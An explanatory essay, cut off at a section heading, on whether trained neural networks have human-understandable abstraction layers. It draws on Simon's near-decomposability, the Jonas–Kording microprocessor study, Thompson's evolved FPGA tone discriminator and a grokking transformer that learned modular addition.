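# Reverse-engineering neural networks that lack clean abstraction layers

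## Abstraction layers in engineered systems, and what a trained network has instead

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that control those steps. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers also call this reverse-engineering because they start from a finished system and work out which algorithm it runs and how its parts carry it out.

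Researchers disagree about how far neural networks can be reverse-engineered, and much of the doubt comes from comparing them with ordinary engineered systems. People can understand an operating system, or a processor with billions of transistors, because its designers divided it into pieces that a person can study one at a time. Training need not divide a network this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as resting on the belief that networks still have a human-understandable description, and adds that the field does not yet share a formal definition of such a description.

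### How engineers keep large machines intelligible

An abstraction layer is a level at which someone can describe a system correctly without knowing how the level below works. A programmer adding two numbers needs to know what addition does but can ignore which processor instructions the compiler picks. The compiler's author needs to know the available instructions but can ignore the logic gates. If the manufacturer moves to a new kind of transistor, the programmer's description of the program stays correct. This works because the levels and parts meet at interfaces, the fixed sets of signals through which one part of a system affects another.

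In a 1972 paper on how to split programs into modules, the software engineer David Parnas proposed starting with the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and giving each one its own module, which hides it from the rest of the program. Programmers call this principle information hiding. Parnas used a small indexing program to compare it with the more obvious approach of making one module per processing step. Under that approach, every module depended on details such as how the text was stored in memory, so changing such a detail meant rewriting all of them. Information hiding also helps people who only want to read a program, because they can safely ignore whatever a module hides.

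Dividing a system into modules reduces the number of interactions someone must check to understand it. Suppose a machine has 100 parts and any part may affect any other. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to check. If the designer sorts the same parts into ten modules of ten that affect each other only through their interfaces, each module contains 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and the modules themselves form another 45. The total is 10 × 45 + 45 = 495, a tenth as many. The reduction is greater for larger machines. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, but only 4,995 if the designer groups the parts in tens and the groups in tens again. Counting pairs understates the difficulty of understanding the undivided machine, because some effects need three parts at once, and 100 parts form 161,700 triples.

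Most real systems don't separate their parts that strictly. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, a lecture on what complex systems in physics, biology and society have in common, Simon (1962) described a looser condition that keeps most of the benefit of strict separation. He called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them.

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has a different temperature. After some hours the cubicles within a room have the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot, and after several days the whole building has almost one temperature. Simon writes the heat flow as a table with one coefficient for each pair of cubicles. If the cubicles are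 sorted by room, the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every coefficient outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over a short time. Over a long time it depends on them only through an aggregate, here their average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

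The average temperature of a room is an abstraction layer that nobody designed, so neural networks may still have such layers without a designer. Simon was cautious about how widely his observation applies. He noted that nearly decomposable systems are extremely rare among all conceivable systems, even if they are common in nature. He also suspected that complex systems without this structure might largely escape human understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than people have. He left open how far people understand the world because it is hierarchic, and how far it only looks hierarchic because they miss the rest.

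### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network with only a few kinds of component. The smallest is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f, in the simplest case one that replaces negative values with zero:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

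The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

A text transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to weight the mixture of information from those positions that it adds to the stream. Blocks of neurons then process each position separately. They read its vector, compute their activations and add a weighted combination of them back to the stream. After the last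 layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test subject, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, 36,864 neurons and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. It is tiny by current standards, but a head in any layer can read what a head in any earlier layer has added to the residual stream. That gives 9,504 pairs of heads that could interact, not counting interactions that involve neurons.

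The residual stream is like an interface in one respect, because components in different layers affect each other only through it. But the interface of a well-designed module also defines what the signals mean, while the network's architecture fixes only how many numbers the residual stream contains.

A neural network's weights get their meaning from training. They begin at random values. The training program feeds in text, compares the network's predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error. It then shifts all the weights a little in that direction and repeats the whole process an enormous number of times.

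### Where the clean layers stop

A running transformer has several good abstraction layers beneath it. The chip treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so nobody has to think about individual voltages. The next layer up is arithmetic. The same weights compute the same function on chips of different makes, apart from small rounding differences. The architecture is the layer above arithmetic, and anyone can describe its heads, neurons and residual stream without mentioning how a chip multiplies matrices.

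*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers still do not know how a model does what it does, even though they have its exact weights, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any internal value as precisely as they like.

The architecture is the highest abstraction layer that a trained network is guaranteed to have. Training need not produce a clean layer above it, in which, for example, one part identifies the subject of a sentence and passes the result to another that picks the verb. Training scores only the outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training text have the same prediction error, even if only one of them divides into separate parts. The usual training objective has no term that rewards such a division. Neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail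 to map cleanly onto meaningful roles, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). Other levels of description may provide better units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, report separable subspaces in networks whose single neurons show no specialisation. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) treats as open the question of when a network can be meaningfully decomposed at all.

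Simon gave a reason to expect modules even in undesigned systems. He imagined two watchmakers, each building watches of 1,000 parts and often interrupted by customers. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. If each added part carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption, the second man needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concluded that the complex systems evolution has had time to produce are mainly those with stable intermediate forms. This argument is hard to apply to training, because a network has all its parts from the first step, the training program adjusts them together, and nothing falls apart between steps. The need for stable intermediate forms is therefore probably not what pushes networks towards modules, if anything does.

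*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes a related problem in maintaining machine-learning products, which it summarises as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input signal shift and the model adapts, the importance of all the other signals may change. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect, and so can changing the learning settings or the choice of data. Strict boundaries are difficult to enforce because engineers turn to machine learning exactly when they cannot specify the behaviour they want without reference to data, so they have no specification to draw the boundary from. The slogan applies to systems that keep learning or are retrained, and does not imply that every neuron in a finished network depends on every other.

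Sculley and colleagues call the problem entanglement. Inside a network, separation can fail in three ways, and they do different kinds of damage:

- Functions share the same units. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several apparently unrelated things, is the standard case, and one proposed cause is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses.) Sharing defeats any attempt to label each unit with one job.
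- Parts change what they do when someone alters another part. This spoils experiments, because removing a part no longer shows what the part contributed. Sculley and colleagues give an example from outside the network: a model adapts to a badly calibrated input, and a silent correction of that input then upsets its predictions.
- Low-level detail decides high-level behaviour, as if the temperature of one cubicle settled what happened in the whole building. In that case there is no higher level at which the detail can safely drop out.

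The physicist Walter Elsasser raised the last possibility about living organisms. He argued that the effects of microscopic structure do not average out and eventually influence the cell at every level. Simon thought Elsasser had overlooked how much hierarchy simplifies. Whether the same is true of neural networks is an empirical question, and a network may have a lot of one form of entanglement and very little of another.

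### Marr's levels and the comparison with decompiling

Researchers lack a level of description between the arithmetic and the behaviour. The usual vocabulary for such levels comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who proposed three for analysing any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices in some notation, such as decimal digits, and follows a procedure: add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds nine, move left. At the implementation level, gears or silicon execute the procedure.

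The same division works for claims about a language model. The claim that it completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the verb form is algorithmic. For He and colleagues, the claim that certain neurons encode the number of the subject belongs to the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers know essentially everything there is to know formally about a network's implementation, but by implementation they mean the matrix multiplications and the hardware. Researchers still have to find out the roles of particular neurons, and under either definition they also have to find the algorithm.

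Olah's informal June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares reverse-engineering a neural network to working out how a program works from its binary, the machine instructions a processor runs. In this comparison, the network's weights correspond to the binary and its architecture to the processor. The activations correspond to the program's memory, and a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, corresponds to a variable.

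Olah uses the comparison to answer a worry about scale. Nobody can understand a network by going through its possible inputs, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the input. Programs have the same problem, but a programmer can read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, but understanding a weight requires knowing what the activations it connects represent, just as understanding y = x + 5 requires knowing what x and y stand for.

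Olah therefore ranks understandable features above modularity. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, but a program whose memory does not divide into variables with coherent meanings would be far harder. He argues that if researchers had understandable features, each weight would connect two things they understood, and they could study the weights one at a time. Polysemantic neurons are the obstacle, and he calls them a really tricky problem.

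The comparison is too favorable to neural networks in one respect, because a compiled program began as source code. Somebody wrote its functions and named its variables, so the person decompiling it knows there was something to recover. A network never had source code, and researchers are still trying to find out whether it has variables at all in the sense Olah needs.

### The argument from missing layers

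Hendrycks and Hiscott drew a pessimistic conclusion from similar considerations in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay that urges funders and laboratories to scale the field down. With Simon's point about human understanding placed at the front, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can understand a large system only if it has parts that they can study separately, or a level at which the details of the parts average out.
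2. Training does not require a network to have such parts, or such a level, above its architecture.
3. A large network's behaviour comes from countless weak, nonlinear interactions between a huge number of components.
4. An explanation short enough for a person to use has to leave most of those interactions out.
5. The omitted interactions decide the unusual cases, and the unusual cases are often where the risks lie.
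6. So no explanation that people can use will account for a large network's behaviour where it matters most.

To support the claim about short explanations, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes. They doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If that were possible, the model itself could presumably be much smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* offers similar evidence about unusual cases. Splitting a classifier into parts can preserve its average performance but still introduce inconsistencies near the decision boundaries, where a small change of input flips the answer.

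Their other evidence is the field's record up to May 2025. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, looked convincing until a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one clear pattern in one dataset responded to quite different sentences in another. A DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task, but the components it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. These failures count against the methods, but they are weaker evidence about whether the networks have separable parts, because a researcher who looks at single neurons will get confusing results if the network's features lie along other directions.

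Training doesn't require a network to have separable parts, but this only means that such parts aren't guaranteed. They weren't guaranteed for the heat in Simon's building either. The demand for a paragraph-sized explanation is too strict, since nobody can explain an operating system in a paragraph, and Olah expects understanding a network to take at least as much work as understanding a large, complicated program. A very long explanation is still usable if a person can read it one piece at a time. The argument therefore depends mostly on the empirical claim about countless weak interactions.

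The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend also contains a tension. They want researchers to work from the top down and study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracing single molecules. But meteorology works because air has a level at which the molecules average out, and temperature and pressure are about as good an abstraction layer as nature offers. The AI Frontiers essay therefore assumes that networks have some such level too. It even offers evidence for one, since models often keep their overall behaviour after someone removes entire layers. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that every small interaction matters. On this reading, Hendrycks and Hiscott object mostly to looking for explanations in neurons and circuits, a circuit being a small subset of a network's units and connections that supposedly produces one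 behaviour.

### What the optimists assume

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the clearest case for the opposite view. They argue that structure forms inside a network as it learns to generalise, and that an explanation should reveal this structure. A network generalises when it does well on data it has not seen, and it can do this only by picking up regularities, which the training data inherit from the world. Regularities also make a shorter description possible. Simon had noted that a structure without any redundancy is its own simplest description, but a network that generalises should have a simpler one. Networks trained on randomised data, by contrast, may memorise the data and never learn to generalise.

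The claim that people can understand the structure goes further. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Under its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. Under its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", their term for concepts that a network uses but that no translation makes accessible to people. They acknowledge that the principle is a conjecture and offer no arguments for its truth, but they think that interpretability is intractable without it.

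Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that compression alone does not bring understanding. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original document but much harder to read. Reverse-engineering needs structure that can also be separated into parts. Training might favour reusable parts, because a computation that serves many contexts saves capacity, but such reuse is already a form of entanglement. If ten behaviours rely on the same component, ten functions share the same units.

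The weak form of the principle is also compatible with much of the pessimists' case. People might come to understand most of what a network does but not the rare failures that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

### Three standards of success

Whether a result helps the optimists therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that nobody interprets a network as such, only at a given scale of precision. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a coarser explanation than someone who wants to guarantee it. The cash register can illustrate three different standards for an explanation.

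The easiest standard to meet is finding and steering a behaviour. The researcher locates something inside the network that is associated with the behaviour, then alters it to change the behaviour. In the register, the equivalent would be finding a wire that, when cut, stops digits from being carried. This standard doesn't require explaining the rest of the system, so a researcher can meet it even in a badly entangled network, as long as the side effects are tolerable.

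Replacement is more demanding because it requires an algorithm that can take the place of the part it describes. Someone who claims that the register adds column by column should be able to write that procedure down, substitute it for the mechanism and get the same totals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that are "runnable", close enough to a program that one could imagine executing them. They also want the intermediate steps to match the network's, because two procedures can reach the same total by different routes. Causal abstraction is the formal version of this requirement, in which interventions on the algorithm's variables have to match interventions on the network's internals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that causal abstraction gives only a yes or a no and makes partial explanations hard to assess.

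The hardest standard is derivation, in which the researcher works out the network's behaviour, including its errors, from its weights. An engineer with the plans of a six-digit cash register can predict, without running it, that it will show a wrong total once the sum passes 9,999.99. Someone who knew only the column-by-column procedure for addition could not predict this, because the error comes from the machine. Similarly, a researcher could replace part of a network with a clean algorithm, find that the outputs agree on every ordinary test, and still not know which inputs make the original fail.

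## Two chips, one designed and one evolved

When an analysis of a system fails, the system may lack abstraction layers, or the analysis may have missed them. Two chips show how hard it is to tell which. The first is a 1970s microprocessor that engineers built in clean layers, but standard methods from neuroscience missed most of them. The second is a circuit that distinguishes two tones. An automatic search produced it without being constrained to use the usual layers, but two researchers still explained a good part of it.

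### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Neuroscientists find it hard to check their methods because nobody knows how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a machine that people understand completely, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's VCS game console. An earlier project had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. A simulator built from that wiring diagram can reproduce the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

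The chip's layers are textbook material. A transistor acts as a switch. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Gates make a one-bit adder, and one-bit adders make an adder for a byte. Above these are the modules: registers that each hold one byte, an arithmetic unit that contains the adder, and a decoder that turns each instruction into signals that switch the other modules on and off. At the top is the instruction cycle, which can be described correctly without mentioning transistors. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next.

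Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead towards that description. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, far more than anyone can record from a brain. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no controller, so the simulations only covered the chip starting them up.

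### What each method found

Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by looking at what an animal can no longer do once that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording did something similar to each transistor in turn. They forced its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. With 1,565 of the transistors, all three games still did. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

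The chip's transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some are Donkey Kong transistors. A game fails alone when it needs a function that the other two happen not to need while starting up. The experiment showed which transistors were necessary but not which gate or register they belonged to. A transistor stuck on is also different from a missing one. Similarly, setting a unit in a language model to zero can have a different effect from setting it to its average, though both are forms of ablation.

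The next method was the tuning curve, a plot of how strongly a neuron responds as some property of the stimulus changes. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

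The wiring diagram was more informative. A statistical algorithm sorted the transistors around three of the registers into types according to their connections, and several of the types made sense. One contained the transistors that store digital state. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. Of all the methods, this one probably came closest to recovering the gate and register layers. But it didn't show what the chip does with its registers, and the types don't correspond to physical differences, because the chip has only one kind of transistor.

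Jonas and Kording also tried to infer connections from activity alone, using Granger causality, a test of whether the past of one signal improves predictions of a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past allows. They averaged activity within regions of the chip and applied the test between regions. It correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it also suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

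Dimensionality reduction looks for a few underlying patterns in the activity of many units. The version that Jonas and Kording used approximates the full table of activity, X, as a product of two much smaller tables without negative entries:

X ≈ WH

One of the small tables lists how strongly each transistor takes part in each pattern, and the other lists how each pattern rises and falls over time. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but someone who knew only them wouldn't know how the chip adds two numbers, or even that it executes instructions.

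Another of Jonas and Kording's results bears on the argument from missing layers, which relies on the claim that a network's behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. They recorded 64 randomly chosen transistors and found almost no correlation between most pairs, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the whole group in real neurons. If a chip with clean modules can also show this combination, it is not good evidence that a system lacks modules.

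### What follows from the failure

The chip had all its layers, but the methods missed them, so a failed analysis doesn't show that layers are absent. Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than the chip. They write that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. The same caution applies to the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list for mechanistic interpretability. But the chip study doesn't support the optimists either, because the tuning curves only looked like discoveries.

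Seol (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Giant Hippocampus*, comparing the chip's 3,510 transistors with the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Seol argues that if the smaller system can't be interpreted even with complete knowledge of it, adding that much complexity cannot help. But the chip can be interpreted, since undergraduates learn how such processors work. Seol is more convincing in saying that the methods lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, which is close to what Jonas and Kording say about adders.

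The obvious objection to the study is that a brain isn't a processor. Jonas and Kording list many of the differences: brains are analog, they do far more in parallel, their neurons have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved. They also argue that many differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small, has no randomness and allows any experiment. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the chip tolerates damage less well. About 44 percent of the single-transistor lesions stopped every game, while most animals can lose individual neurons without much harm. A method that averages over many redundant parts could therefore fail on the chip and still be useful on a brain.

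The experiments were also crude. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording accept that damaging single transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation. They reply that neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single computation in an animal either. This is a fair defence of the study as a comment on neuroscience, but it doesn't apply to neural networks, where researchers can choose any input and alter any activation. Jonas and Kording also used textbook methods, including a linear method on a system full of switches, and they expect methods designed to look for hierarchy to do better.

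### A circuit that nobody designed

Thompson's circuit raises the opposite problem, because no designer gave it layers to find. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) explains why designers impose layers. Without them, an engineer would need equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon, all interacting at once. Designers avoid this by restricting themselves to separate parts with limited interactions. Thompson wanted to see what a search process would produce without those restrictions.

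Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in a memory. Rewriting the memory changes the physical circuit. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle lasts 1 millisecond at 1 kHz and 0.1 milliseconds at 10 kHz. The cells therefore had to measure intervals many thousands of times longer than their own reaction time, which many people thought couldn't be done.

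Thompson's program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, and added up the output voltage during each tone. The score was proportional to

|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz tones)|

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that Thompson set so that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by recombining high-scoring strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

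The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input, and by around generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. In between, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson searched for the largest set of cells that he could fix at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left only 32 cells that mattered. Some of these had no path of wires to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse. The output of one such cell was not connected to anything, although two active connections ran through the cell, and fixing its function degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or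 electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a wiring diagram.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. At about 31 °C, close to the middle of the range in which it had evolved, it separated the two tones by a wide margin. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to flicker. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone flickered instead. The circuit could measure time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

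Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, where the score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had a perfect circuit again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost performance, but another worked perfectly.

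Adapting to one new place therefore didn't make the best circuit portable. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later built a controlled environment for this, which he called the Evolvatron, according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021). The first experiment gave some grounds for hope, because the circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10 °C range that the population had experienced during evolution. Variation during the search seems to produce tolerance of that same variation, which is much weaker than the independence from physical detail that digital designers get.

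### How far the later analysis got

Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, tried to work out how the circuit tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. They first drew its logic diagram as if it were an ordinary digital circuit, and divided the diagram into three parts, A, B and C. According to the diagram, whenever the input goes high, parts A and B settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, and part C just holds the output steady. But the input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the 1 kHz tone and for 50 microseconds in each cycle of the 10 kHz tone. The circuit would therefore be inactive for almost the whole pulse it has to measure, yet its output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

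Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they measured the chip's power consumption, brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time, and built a small detector for pulses too brief to observe directly. None of these tests found any activity during the pulse. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate small chips ever reproduced its behaviour.

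They then went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. Its immediate predecessor had shown no such response, but the two circuits had exactly the same logic diagram. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell's unused input came from. Low-level detail decided high-level behaviour in Thompson's circuit, and a description in terms of logic gates cannot capture the difference between these two circuits.

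Even so, Thompson and Layzell explained a lot. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, and the way it starts depends on how long the pulse lasted. Parts B and C turn the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this process well and could simulate it. They could also account for the cells with no connection to the output. These cells all lie beside or on the paths from A to the other two parts, and interfering with them has much the same effect as changing the signal delays along those paths. They could not explain how the length of the pulse affects part A's starting state. They ruled out several candidates, including heating, and guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges while the input is high.

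The incomplete explanation was still enough to address an engineer's practical worry that such a strange circuit might work for weeks and then misbehave. Thompson and Layzell showed that every high input resets the circuit to the same stable logic state, so a slow drift into failure is very unlikely. They reached this conclusion using the logic diagram, which had failed to explain how the circuit tells the tones apart. An abstraction can evidently help answer one question about a system even if it doesn't help with another.

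Other evolved circuits have been harder to analyze. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell on their attempts to evolve oscillators. Even the designs that solved the problem legitimately were often impossible to understand in later analysis.

### Digital hardware as a shield

Training a neural network resembles Thompson's experiment in that both reward only the output. However, researchers have evolved modular networks by changing what selection rewards.

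The important difference between Thompson's circuit and a neural network is how each depends on its hardware. Thompson's program tested every candidate on a physical chip, so any electrical effect that raised the score could spread through the population. Small changes in voltage or temperature normally don't affect a neural network's digital arithmetic, so training cannot come to depend on them. The same weights therefore work on different chips, while Thompson's circuit got worse on another chip of the same model. Researchers can also read a network's activations without disturbing them, whereas Thompson and Layzell's probes sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour they were meant to measure.

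Digital hardware keeps training from exploiting physical effects beneath the arithmetic, but training can still exploit any small numerical effect among the neurons that reduces the error, just as Thompson's search could exploit any electrical effect among the cells. His circuit shows that a search that rewards only results can produce a design that depends on such details. Researchers can only find out whether neural networks also depend on them by studying the weights and activations.

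Abstraction layers can fail in designed circuits too. Whitley and colleagues designed an oscillator by hand, connecting the cells of an FPGA in sequence without a clock, and loaded the same configuration onto four chips of the same model at room temperature. The four circuits were identical at the level of logic gates, but they oscillated at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. Ordinary digital designs avoid this problem with a clock, which gives every gate time to settle before anything reads its output. A description in 0s and 1s is reliable only for circuits that follow such timing rules.

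## A network that learned modular addition

The two chips don't show whether training produces the kind of tangle that Thompson's search did. In at least one case, training produced something much tidier. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, and found an algorithm that can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. Other researchers have since examined many networks of the same kind, but they still disagree about how many different algorithms these networks use. They can also prove much weaker claims from the explanation than experiments suggest.

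### The task and the network

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112. A sum that goes past 112 starts again from 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives a symbol for a, a symbol for b, and then an equals sign. The 113 number symbols are arbitrary, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

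The transformer has a single layer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low, as if it had memorised a table. Its accuracy on those unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. This delay makes the network a good test of the optimists' argument that a network which generalises must have learned some regularity.

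### Addition as rotation

The network's algorithm places every number on a circle. For some whole number k, called the frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. It then combines these values using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

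The result is the position on the circle that corresponds to the sum. Going past 113 needs no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the same point. For every candidate answer c, a third identity measures how close c is to that position:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The last step only multiplies the two computed values by cos(wc) and sin(wc), which don't depend on the input, so the network can store them in its weights. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

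A smaller version with modulus 7 can be worked out by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 5, so that the sum is 8 and the right answer is 1. At frequency 1 each step on the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. With the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the score of each candidate c is

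score(c) = cos(2π(8−c)/7) + cos(4π(8−c)/7) + cos(6π(8−c)/7)

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong candidate gets the same three numbers in a different order, so they all score −0.5.

The right answer would also win with the first frequency alone, but only by 1 to 0.62. On a circle with 113 positions, its neighbours would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The transformer gets a larger margin by using five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, its immediate neighbours would score about −2, and the wrong answers would average close to zero.

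### The evidence from weights, activations and ablations

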